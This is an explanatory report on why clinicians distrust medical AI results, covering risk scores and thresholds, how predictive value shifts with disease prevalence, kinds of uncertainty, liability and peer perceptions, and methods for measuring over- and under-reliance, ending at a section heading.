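# Clinicians' distrust of medical AI and how to communicate the uncertainty of its results

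## What a clinician sees when an AI system gives a result

A medical AI system is a computer program that estimates something about a patient, such as a diagnosis or the chance of getting worse, from data such as scans, blood tests and clinical notes. Most use machine learning. Developers fit a mathematical model to the records of past patients whose diagnoses they already know, and a hospital then runs the model on new patients. The result is advice, and the physician still makes the final decision for ethical and legal reasons, as Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) note in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

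A clinician has to decide whether to act on each result or set it aside. Clinicians sometimes doubt results that are right and follow results that are wrong. How well they choose depends partly on what appears on the screen and partly on what they know about the number behind the result.

### The forms a result takes

The simplest output is a risk score. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the US company Epic Systems supplies with its hospital records software, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a test of the model in a network of three hospitals around Boston, explains that a higher score means a higher risk but is not an absolute probability. A score of 40 therefore does not mean that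 40 in 100 such patients will develop sepsis. Other systems do give probabilities, and then it matters whether these match observed frequencies, which statisticians call calibration.

The clinician often sees an alert, a message that appears when the score passes a certain level. Some systems use colours. The model in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* has a traffic light that turns amber at a score of 50 and red at 80.

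Imaging systems mark their findings on the image. hChestXR, a commercial product, checks each chest X-ray for eight findings, including fluid around the lung and broken ribs. It draws a coloured box around anything it counts as present and prints a confidence score from 1 to 100 beside it. When Damar and Yaman (2026) studied it in a Turkish emergency department for *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, the output typically arrived four minutes after the X-ray.

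A system can also rank several diagnoses by likelihood. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* (Zhu, Bak and Gao, 2026) describes a model called CareNet that classifies breathless emergency patients as having heart failure, a flare-up of chronic lung disease, pneumonia or something else.

The newest form of result is a written answer from a language model, a system that generates text. It may come without a number, so the reader has only the wording to judge it by. The wording is a poor guide. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that fluent text can leave out critical alternatives and convey unjustified certainty.

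### How a score becomes an alert

Every alert and every coloured box depends on a threshold, the score at which the system starts to treat a patient as positive. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists. If a model's output for a patient is 0.6, the system treats the patient as positive when the threshold is 0.5 but negative when it is 0.7.

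With a lower threshold, the system flags more patients who have the condition, but also more who don't. This raises sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and reduces specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

The choice of alert threshold can greatly change how many cases a system catches. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate within twelve hours. Its developers first set the threshold at 0.72. Only 621 of 160,748 stretches of patient time exceeded it, and the system caught 4.3 percent of the stretches that preceded a deterioration. With a threshold of 0.153, it caught 35 percent, and 28 percent of its alerts were correct. To catch 90 percent, it would have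 to raise roughly 12 alerts for every correct one.

The same score can also set off an alert in one health system but not in another. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. Their *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14, 29, 35 or 37, depending on the health system. With those thresholds, a patient scoring 30 would set off an alert in two of the systems but not in the other two.

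Clinicians seldom know what score a finding must reach before an AI system marks it. Zhu and colleagues tabulate 18 studies of AI for diagnosing pneumonia and record a threshold, or the rule for choosing one, for only three. The manufacturer of hChestXR set the threshold at 50, so the system left an image unmarked whether a finding scored 2 or 49, and even the researchers could not obtain scores below 50.

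### One model in two hospitals

A clinician who sees an alert wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, which describe the model, it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

If 1,000 patients come to a hospital short of breath and 200 of them have pneumonia, a model with a sensitivity of 80 percent flags 160 of the 200 and misses 40. With a specificity of 90 percent, it also wrongly flags 80 of the 800 patients without pneumonia and does not flag the other 720. Of its 240 alerts, 160 are correct, so its positive predictive value is 67 percent.

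Now move the model to a hospital where 5 percent of breathless patients have pneumonia, and suppose sensitivity and specificity stay as they were. Of 1,000 patients 50 are ill, and the model flags 40 of them. But 950 are not ill, and a tenth of these, 95, get an alert as well. Only 40 of 135 alerts are right, or 30 percent. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

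where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. The table adds a third setting, general practice, with figures rounded to whole patients.

| Per 1,000 breathless patients | First hospital (20% have pneumonia) | Second hospital (5%) | General practice (2.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 160 | 40 | 22 |
| False alerts | 80 | 95 | 97 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 30% | 18% |
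| Pneumonia among patients with no alert | 5.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The last row runs the other way. Where pneumonia is rare an alert means less, but the absence of an alert is more reassuring.

Base rates do differ this much between real settings, though the model is invented. *Epidemiology, prehospital care and outcomes of patients arriving by ambulance with dyspnoea* reports that 22.7 percent of breathless patients who came to Australian and New Zealand emergency departments by ambulance had a lower respiratory infection, a category that includes pneumonia. Of the emergency visits used for CareNet, 13 percent involved pneumonia. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea* gives the 2.7 percent in the table for general practice.

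Real systems show almost the same drop. *AETHER* describes a smartphone video system that checks whether transplanted tissue is still getting blood after surgery. The system has a sensitivity of 83 percent and a specificity of 89 percent. In the study group, 24 percent of patients had a problem, and 71 percent of the system's warnings were right. *AETHER* projects that 29 percent of warnings would be right if 5 percent of patients had a problem, which is a more realistic rate.

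This drop may not be visible in product brochures, because studies for regulatory approval commonly use groups in which about half the patients are ill. Klontzas and colleagues give the example of an approved AI system that detects blood clots in the lung with a sensitivity of 94 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. If half the patients had clots, about 95 percent of its alerts would be correct. At a hospital where 3 percent of patients have them, 37 percent of its alerts are correct.

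Assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to another is a simplification. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test developed where disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. The share of alerts that are right still falls, but by less. If sensitivity in the second hospital dropped to 70 percent and specificity rose to 93 percent, about 34 percent of alerts would be right.

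Clinicians are unlikely to make this correction in their heads. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. They asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has 100 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. The typical respondent answered 95 percent, but the right answer is 2 percent. A hospital that gives its staff only the sensitivity and specificity of a new system leaves them to do the hardest step, which is working out how likely a positive result is to be correct.

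An alert with a low predictive value can still be useful, depending on what clinicians do in response. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that 40 to 50 percent of alerts from software that looks for bleeding in the brain are false in unselected emergency patients. It judges this burden manageable because an alert only moves a scan up the radiologist's queue. The same alert would be far too weak a basis for treatment.

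### Two kinds of doubt about one patient

Predictive values describe groups of patients. A model can be uncertain about a single patient for two reasons, and *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* has an example of each. Its model uses blood markers to estimate whether a person's immune system is primed for allergy.

For people with a middling level of the antibody IgE and a normal count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, the estimate is 0.443. Some people with these markers are sensitized and others are not, so the uncertainty does not come from a flaw in the model. This is case uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty in the technical literature, which means that the patient's findings are ambiguous. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* defines it as the error that would remain even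 for the best possible model with unlimited examples, and adds that a human could do no better. More training data will not reduce it, but a different kind of information, such as another test, can help.

People with low IgE and a very high eosinophil count are rare, and the model's estimate for them is based on only 36 participants. A different 36 might have produced quite a different estimate. This uncertainty, which comes from having too little relevant data, is called model uncertainty or epistemic uncertainty. Data from more patients of this kind would reduce it.

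Two patients can have similar risk scores that are not equally reliable. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) estimated the risk of heart disease for two people, then refitted the model on 1,000 random resamplings of the data to see how much each estimate changed. The first patient's risk was 55 percent and typically shifted by about 8 percentage points. The second patient's was 65 percent and typically shifted by about 15, so they suggested gathering more information on that patient before making a decision.

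The two kinds of doubt call for different responses. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends managing the risk when the biology is variable, and seeking more data or an expert's opinion when the model has a gap. According to the paper, most clinical systems combine both into one confidence score, so a clinician can mistake missing training data for a difficult case.

### Trust and reliance

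Trust here means a clinician's belief that a system's results are sound. Küper and colleagues use the definition of the automation researchers Lee and See, who call trust "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75 percent of 57 respondents said they trusted AI for stable ward patients, and 44 percent said they trusted it for critically ill patients.

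Reliance is whether the clinician's final decision follows the system's result. A questionnaire does not capture this behaviour, and the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cautions that reliance can vary even when self-reported confidence stays the same.

Over-reliance means following a wrong result. Psychologists call it automation bias when it comes from a habit of deferring to machines. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct result. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. In the first hospital of the pneumonia example, that would mean acting on the 160 correct alerts, setting aside the 80 false ones and finding the 40 patients the system missed. No clinician will manage all of this, but examining patients and asking questions gives clinicians a chance of spotting some of the errors.

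In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare*, Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury (2020) argue for an "optimal" level of trust that keeps some scepticism, because a clinician with maximum trust accepts every recommendation, including the wrong ones. They concede that nobody knows how to quantify this level. Experiments support their concern. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of such studies, clinicians' prior attitudes to AI, including trust, influenced how readily they accepted its advice in 10 of 11 studies, and wrong advice generally made their performance worse. Raising trust across the board therefore leads clinicians to accept more wrong advice as well as more correct advice.

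Küper and colleagues' own experiment provides serious evidence for the opposing view. They asked 223 dermatologists to classify pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. In 1,384 decisions, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched in only 139 of them. In another 569, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist switched in 82. These losses offset much of the gains, so accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. Always following the AI's advice would have raised accuracy much more, since the AI was right more than twice as often as the dermatologist when they disagreed.

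More trust would have helped those dermatologists with those pictures, but the researchers controlled when the advice was right, and a hospital can't. A clinician who learned to act on every pneumonia alert in the first hospital would be right two times in three there, but only three times in ten in the second hospital, with the same software and screen. Some way of telling when to follow a result would help in both places.

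Helping clinicians decide how much to rely on an AI system's results takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to find out why clinicians distrust a result, because some of their reasons will be good, and to measure whether they rely on the system too much or too little. The next steps are to estimate how uncertain each prediction is, choose how to display that uncertainty, and decide when the system should show no prediction. Written answers from language models need their own methods. Clinicians also need to know the limits of the data behind a system, which regulators increasingly have rules about. Telling them about a known bias may not improve their decisions, so its effect needs testing before anyone counts on it. Training and regular checks on reliance come last and continue for as long as the system is in use.

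## Finding out why clinicians distrust a result

A hospital needs to know why clinicians distrust an AI result, because better information about uncertainty could help with some reasons much more than others. It could help a good deal when a clinician ignores an alert because the last five were false, but hardly at all when the clinician ignores it because colleagues look down on doctors who use AI.

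An investigation of clinicians' distrust should also establish whether the reason for it is good. Distrust is warranted when the system is wrong so often, in that hospital and for that kind of patient, that following it would do harm or waste effort. It is provisionally warranted when nobody has checked how often the system is wrong there. It is unwarranted when the results are sound and the clinician's objection is irrelevant to them.

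Surveys about AI in general are a poor guide to why clinicians distrust a particular result. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians. Of those asked about their practice, 72 percent used at least one AI application there, but only 17 percent used AI to help with diagnosis. Using it for summaries and paperwork was more common. A doctor who is happy to let software draft a discharge letter may still not want it to interpret a scan.

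### False alarms and the Epic sepsis model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model deserved much of the distrust it met. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model alerted in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis.

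Twelve percent of alerts were right. About 5 percent of patients without an alert also had sepsis, so a clinician learned rather little from an alert. The model was also weakest where staff most needed help, since it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not already treated promptly with antibiotics.

Researchers often sum up such a model in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team measured 0.63. Tuttle and colleagues note that the AUROC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside tests of the first version.

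The first version of Epic's sepsis model applied one fixed formula everywhere. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which is trained on each hospital's own patients and uses a newer consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems in 2026 and measured an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. The patients and methods differed from those in Michigan, so the results are not directly comparable, but the improvement looks real.

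It did not end the false alarms. Positive predictive value was still low in the 2026 test, and staff still received many alerts. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally, plan how staff will handle false positives, and silence some alerts.

A nurse who learned to ignore the first version may therefore be partly right about the second. Most alerts may still be false, but the score now separates sicker from healthier patients much better than it did in Michigan. Telling staff what share of alerts on their ward are right can help them decide how to respond, but only a different threshold, fewer repeat alerts or a better model will reduce the number of interruptions.

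Radiologists have the same complaint about imaging software. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians in Belgium, seven of whom had used AI in their practice. Several said such systems favour sensitivity over specificity. One radiologist expected the AI to catch probably every cancer, but also to flag a good deal that was not cancer. This radiologist still read every scan in the usual way, so the software saved no time.

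### When the software finds nothing

Clinicians can trust one kind of result from a system and doubt another. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* (Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of emergency staff at a two-site Danish hospital, where software draws a red box around suspected fractures on X-rays. Of 56 respondents, 54 said they felt more confident in their own assessment when the software marked a fracture. Only 32 felt more confident ruling out a fracture when it marked nothing, and 21 disagreed that it helped them do so.

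This surprised the researchers. Developers usually tune fracture software to miss as few fractures as possible and accept more false alarms in return, so an image with no marked fracture should be more reliable than one with a mark. But the staff doubted unmarked images when they expected a fracture, and in those cases their doubt is reasonable.

Suppose the software catches 90 percent of fractures and correctly leaves 85 percent of healthy bones unmarked. One patient has a sore wrist and, on examination, a 20 percent chance of a fracture. If the software marks nothing, the chance falls to about 3 percent. Another patient has a visibly bent wrist and an 80 percent chance of a fracture, which the same result lowers only to about 32 percent. A clinician would have good reason to distrust the result for the second patient but not for the first.

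Data from the hospital could settle much of this. Its staff already review the emergency X-rays the next day, so they could count how often a patient with an unmarked image turned out to have a fracture, and make a separate count for patients in whom the examining clinician had strongly suspected one.

High trust alone would not show that the tool was worth having. In the Danish survey, 38 of the 56 respondents trusted the software to detect fractures correctly and 46 preferred having it. But the researchers compared records from before, during and after its introduction and found no significant difference in the number of patients whose treatment changed after the next-day review.

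### Answers that come without doubts or reasons

A radiologist told Koshmanova and colleagues, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." An unsure physician will normally keep several possibilities open, but the software always gives an answer. The physicians in the study thought AI would be most valuable in the grey zones of prostate cancer diagnosis, but they also had the least confidence in it there.

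Information about uncertainty addresses this reason for distrust more directly than any other. A system can report that a case is close to the decision threshold, list more than one diagnosis or decline to answer. The distrust is warranted when software gives a plain yes or no for an ambiguous scan, and just as warranted when it displays a confidence score that has little to do with how often it is right.

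Clinicians also complain that they cannot see how a system reached its result. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* surveyed 57 critical care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. It is the source of the figures of 75 percent trust for stable ward patients and 44 percent for intensive care. All 57 clinicians rated transparency as important or very important, and 79 percent agreed that understanding how an AI produces its results increases their trust. Only 47 percent agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

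The researchers also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them mock alerts recommending a change of intravenous fluid. Seven preferred a thorough explanation with a link to the study behind the recommendation, and two wanted a short message with the link. One emergency physician would accept a "black box" as long as its result made sense.

A probability only partly addresses this complaint, because it shows how often results like this one are wrong but doesn't help the clinician find the error. If the screen shows that a score jumped because of a heart rate of 190, a nurse can check whether a sensor has slipped. But the 79 percent is based on what clinicians say about their own trust, so it doesn't show that explanations help them reject wrong results. A plausible explanation might make a wrong result more persuasive.

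### Bad data, unfamiliar patients and missing tests

The Emory interviewees traced many of their doubts to the data rather than the algorithm. "There's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs," the emergency physician said. A nurse wanted to know who had entered the information. An intensive care physician worried that what holds for the majority might not hold for patients from groups with little data.

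These are different problems, and uncertainty estimates help with only some of them. If a patient is unlike those the model was trained on, a good estimate of model uncertainty may rise, alerting the clinician. But a blood pressure entered in the wrong patient's record can look normal, and the model will then produce a confident result based on someone else's reading. That hospital has to fix its records and monitors. If the training data include few patients from a whole group, clinicians need to know that before they use the system.

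Many clinicians want proof that the system works. In the AMA survey, 88 percent said that validation of safety and effectiveness would be important for them to adopt AI, and 86 percent said the same of privacy assurances. The Belgian physicians named the measures they would want to see, including false positives, negative predictive value and whether the system gives the same answer twice.

They have good reason to ask. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic models, including ones that predict sepsis, deterioration and unplanned readmission. The models performed worse in those tests than in Epic's own reports, and their performance varied widely. Wong and colleagues add that health systems commonly switch on sepsis prediction tools without testing them internally. Those health systems should have tested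 the tools before clinicians had to ask.

Showing an uncertainty figure beside each result does not resolve this distrust, since the figure comes from the same untested system. Somebody has to check the figures against what happened to real patients. Once a hospital has done so, sharing the findings with clinicians is one of the easier ways to address their distrust.

### Who answers for a mistake

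The physicians Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed accepted that they remain responsible, but pointed out that they do not control how the software works. One radiologist thought that software was not worth the money if radiologists had to supervise everything and carry the responsibility as well. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41 percent of radiologists expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Some hospitals also keep the AI's markings permanently on the stored images, so a lawyer could later see a finding that a radiologist dismissed.

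Experiments with members of the public suggest that these worries are partly justified. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a study in which 2,000 US adults each read one of four stories. In each story, an AI recommended standard or unusual care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants blamed physicians less for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce blame.

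*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) had mock jurors read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73 percent sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, against 50 percent if the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer the figures were about 79 and 64 percent. Telling jurors the AI's error rates made them less likely to side with the patient.

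That last result gives hospitals a reason to record how often a system's warnings are false. If nine in ten are false, a radiologist who overruled one has a much better defence when the jury hears that figure. Error rates can therefore ease the fear of liability somewhat, but they don't determine who is liable. A real jury might also respond differently, because the mock jurors read only a short account of a case and heard no expert witnesses or arguments. Physicians in the AMA survey ranked clear liability rules among their top priorities for regulation.

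Fear of liability can lead to over-reliance as well as under-reliance. A radiologist who has read the Bernstein study might reasonably conclude that it is safest to follow up everything the AI marks, even findings that look harmless. A hospital should therefore not assume that staff who act on nearly every alert trust the system.

### What colleagues and patients might think

Some clinicians may avoid AI because of how using it looks to their colleagues. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 276 clinicians at the Johns Hopkins hospital system. Each read about a physician choosing a new medicine for a patient with diabetes. The physician used no AI in one version, used generative AI as the main tool for the decision in another, and used it only to verify a decision in the third.

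| Average rating of the physician | No AI | AI as a check | AI as the main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience provided (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Raters scored the physician's clinical skill more than two points lower when the physician used AI as the main tool, and just under one point lower when the physician used it as a check. They still considered AI somewhat useful, giving it 4.30 out of 7 for helping to make assessments accurate, slightly above the midpoint, and 4.96 if the hospital had customized it.

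The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, so those who took part may not be typical. They judged one imaginary physician in the summer of 2024, and attitudes may have softened since. Still, a confidence score will not remove the problem the experiment describes. A hospital has more to gain from saying openly when it expects staff to consult the system, and from asking them to form their own view first. Yang and colleagues think that forming a view first may also make it easier to consider other diagnoses, because a clinician who starts with the AI's answer may look mainly for evidence that confirms it.

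The label "AI" can put clinicians off. Eight of the 11 Emory interviewees preferred a mock alert that did not mention AI, and one intensive care physician who does AI research said that people were getting burnt out by the term. The mock alerts also differed in other ways, so the label may not fully explain the preference. Removing it would still be a poor remedy, because clinicians need to know that a recommendation came from a model to judge how it might be wrong.

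Clinicians also seem to misjudge how comfortable their patients are with AI. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup survey from November 2026 in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, provided that a clinician could review and override them. Only 36 percent of primary care clinicians believed that their patients were comfortable with such decisions, according to *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026). The 36 percent figure does not measure clinicians' own trust in AI.

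If clinicians hold back because they expect patients to object, it may help to tell them about Koshmanova and colleagues' survey of 51 prostate cancer patients. Of these patients, 45 percent wanted AI tools in their own diagnosis, but another 45 percent were unsure. The patients the researchers interviewed were less forgiving of an AI's mistakes than of a doctor's.

### Keeping control of the decision

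In the AMA survey, 85 percent of physicians wanted to be responsible for, or have a say in, whether their practice adopts AI. The Belgian radiologists instead described commercial pressure to buy software and a fear of missing out if they refused. At Emory, 10 of the 11 interviewees preferred a mock alert that let them opt in to the AI's recommendation over one that made them opt out.

Clinicians' desire for control probably explains part of the drop in their trust in AI for very sick patients. The Emory researchers interpret the drop as a belief that such decisions need more human judgement, rather than as distrust of AI in general. But in interviews, five of the clinicians worked through an imaginary case of septic shock, in which infection causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and were more open to AI for harder choices, such as which drug to use to raise the blood pressure, than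 for routine steps such as the first fluids, where they saw little need for it. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but a hospital should ask about particular decisions as well as how ill the patient is.

Uncertainty information can support clinicians' control by showing them which results most need their own judgement. It cannot replace the ability to overrule the system or a say in which system the hospital chooses.

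### Diagnosing the reason in one's own hospital

Published surveys show what to look for, but the mix of reasons will differ between wards. The first step is to check whether distrust is why staff avoid the system. When Jul and colleagues asked Danish staff why they had sometimes not used the fracture software, 21 blamed the delay in getting its result, 14 did not trust the result and five were already sure of the diagnosis. The researchers then timed the software and found that its result took eight minutes on average and sometimes 23. If the X-ray was already open on the screen, the red box did not appear until the user closed the image and reopened it. A clinician who left the image open could easily have concluded that the software had found nothing.

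Watching people work can reveal this sort of problem faster than asking them about trust. One of the Danish researchers followed a trauma nurse over five days and recorded how long each of 52 patients spent at every stage.

Interviews work best when they concern a particular result that the clinician recently rejected. Asking "What made you set this alert aside?" is more likely to bring up the bad sensor or the patient who had just come back from surgery than asking "Do you trust the system?", which tends to get a general opinion. A hospital can start with a few interviews. The Emory team heard no new themes after the tenth, although it was interviewing a fairly narrow group. It helps to include people who never open the system and to have someone other than its sponsor ask the questions. Several of the Emory researchers were involved in a trial of a similar alert, and they acknowledge that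 this may have biased their study in favour of AI.

The hospital can then turn the common answers into a short list of override reasons that appears when someone dismisses an alert. The list should take one click and have a free-text option, or busy staff will choose whatever is at the top. Even so, a reviewer should compare a sample of the chosen reasons with the patients' notes.

Local validation shows whether those reasons are right. The hospital takes data from several months of its own patients, including those who set off no alert, and agrees on what counts as having the condition before looking at the scores. It then applies the threshold staff use and counts correct alerts, false alerts and missed cases for each ward. A useful alert can look false afterwards, because early treatment may have prevented the event it predicted. The hospital can avoid this problem by running the system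 for a period without showing anyone its results.

Comparing clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts with the patients' outcomes separates warranted from unwarranted distrust. In the invented example of the first hospital's pneumonia model, 160 of 240 alerts (67 percent) were right. Suppose clinicians dismissed 90 of the alerts. In 30 cases they wrote that known heart failure explained the breathlessness, and four of those patients had pneumonia. That reason was usually good, and the developers might learn from it. In the other 60 cases they wrote that the system is usually wrong, and 40 of those patients had pneumonia. That is the same 67 percent as for all alerts, so the clinicians who gave this reason had no special knowledge of which alerts to reject.

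| Reason a clinician gives | How to check it | If the reason is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alerts are usually false | Compare alerts with final diagnoses on that ward | Change the threshold, silence repeats or withdraw the alert | Show staff the ward's own figures |
| It misses cases | Count patients with the condition who set off no alert | Tell staff which kinds of case it misses | Show how often "nothing found" is correct |
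| My patients are different | Measure accuracy in that group alone | Restrict use or retrain the model | Share the group's results |
| I would get the blame | Ask the hospital's lawyers and insurer | Put in writing who answers for what | Explain the existing cover |
| Colleagues would think less of me | Survey staff anonymously | Agree on when to consult the system | Publish the answers |
| The result comes too late | Time it from the clinician's side | Fix the delivery | Ask again, since another reason may lie behind it |

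If a ward has seen only ten patients from a particular group, accurate results for all ten do not prove that a clinician who doubts the model is wrong. The hospital should say that it does not yet know whether the doubt is justified, and keep recording results. It should also repeat the check whenever the supplier changes the model, since the Epic case shows how much a new version can differ from the one staff remember.

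## Measuring whether clinicians rely on the AI too much or too little

Clinicians' reliance on an AI can differ from their trust in it, so a hospital that wants to measure reliance has to compare their decisions before and after they see the AI's result.

### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

Of the 140 studies in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 57 measured trust. Forty-one of these used clinicians' own ratings, 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the system, and only six checked whether trust matched how often the system was right.

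Clinicians' ratings of advice can differ a good deal from how they act on it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers labelled them as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. The 138 radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI. But the label made no significant difference to their diagnostic accuracy, so they seem to have followed the advice about as readily under either label.

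The gap also appears with real AI text. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and nine physicians on 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a recommendation from a language model. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748).

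Trust has some connection with behaviour. In the dermatology experiment by Küper and colleagues, trust scores explained 5.8 percent of the variation in how far participants moved towards the AI's answer. Dermatologists with higher scores more often switched to correct advice, but also more often gave in to wrong advice. A hospital therefore can't conclude from a higher trust score after a training course that its staff now make better decisions.

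### Recording each decision twice

The usual behavioural test has four steps:

1. The clinician examines the case without the AI and records a diagnosis.
2. The clinician sees the AI's result.
3. The clinician records a final diagnosis, which may be the same as before.
4. Researchers compare all three answers with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, and sort the cases by who was right at first.

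*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people handle AI advice, points out that cases in which the clinician and the AI agree from the start provide little evidence about reliance. If both diagnose pneumonia, nobody can tell whether the AI influenced the clinician. Counting how often final decisions match the AI's results therefore exaggerates reliance. In the dermatology experiment, the clinician and the AI were both right from the start in 53 percent of cases.

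Two rates summarize what happens when they disagree:

switching rate = cases in which the clinician changes to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases in which only the AI was right at first

holding-firm rate = cases in which the clinician keeps a correct answer ÷ all cases in which only the clinician was right at first

The technical names are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives Schemmer and colleagues' formal definitions.

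Suppose clinicians have to say whether each patient has pneumonia, and they disagree with the AI about 100 patients. Because the answer is either yes or no, exactly one side is right each time. The AI is right in 60 of these cases and the clinicians in the other 40.

| Who was right at first | Clinician switches to the AI's answer | Clinician keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI (60 cases) | 30, now right | 30, still wrong |
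| The clinician (40 cases) | 16, now wrong | 24, still right |

The switching rate is 30 out of 60, or 50 percent, and the holding-firm rate is 24 out of 40, or 60 percent. The clinicians end with 54 right answers, more than the 40 they would have had without the AI but fewer than the 60 they would have had by always following it. To beat 60, they would have to switch in more than 36 of the 60 cases or hold firm in more than 30 of the 40, with the other count unchanged.

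Neither rate means much alone, because a clinician who always follows the AI has a perfect switching rate but a holding-firm rate of zero. The number of cases behind each rate matters too. If the AI had been right in only 30 of the 100 disagreements, the same two rates would have produced 57 right answers, fewer than the 70 the clinicians would have got by ignoring the AI.

A small study gives only a rough estimate. With 40 cases, a holding-firm rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, or more if a few clinicians supplied most of the cases. Disagreements also take time to collect. In the dermatology experiment, one side was right and the other wrong in 36 percent of cases, so collecting 100 such disagreements would take about 275 cases.

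When clinicians give a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers can measure how far they move toward the AI's answer. The weight of advice is the change in the clinician's answer divided by the difference between the clinician's first answer and the AI's. A dermatologist who starts at a 30 percent chance of cancer, sees the AI's 80 percent and ends at 40 percent has moved 10 points out of a possible 50, a weight of 0.2. This measure captures partial changes of mind that the two rates miss.

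### Two ways the test can mislead

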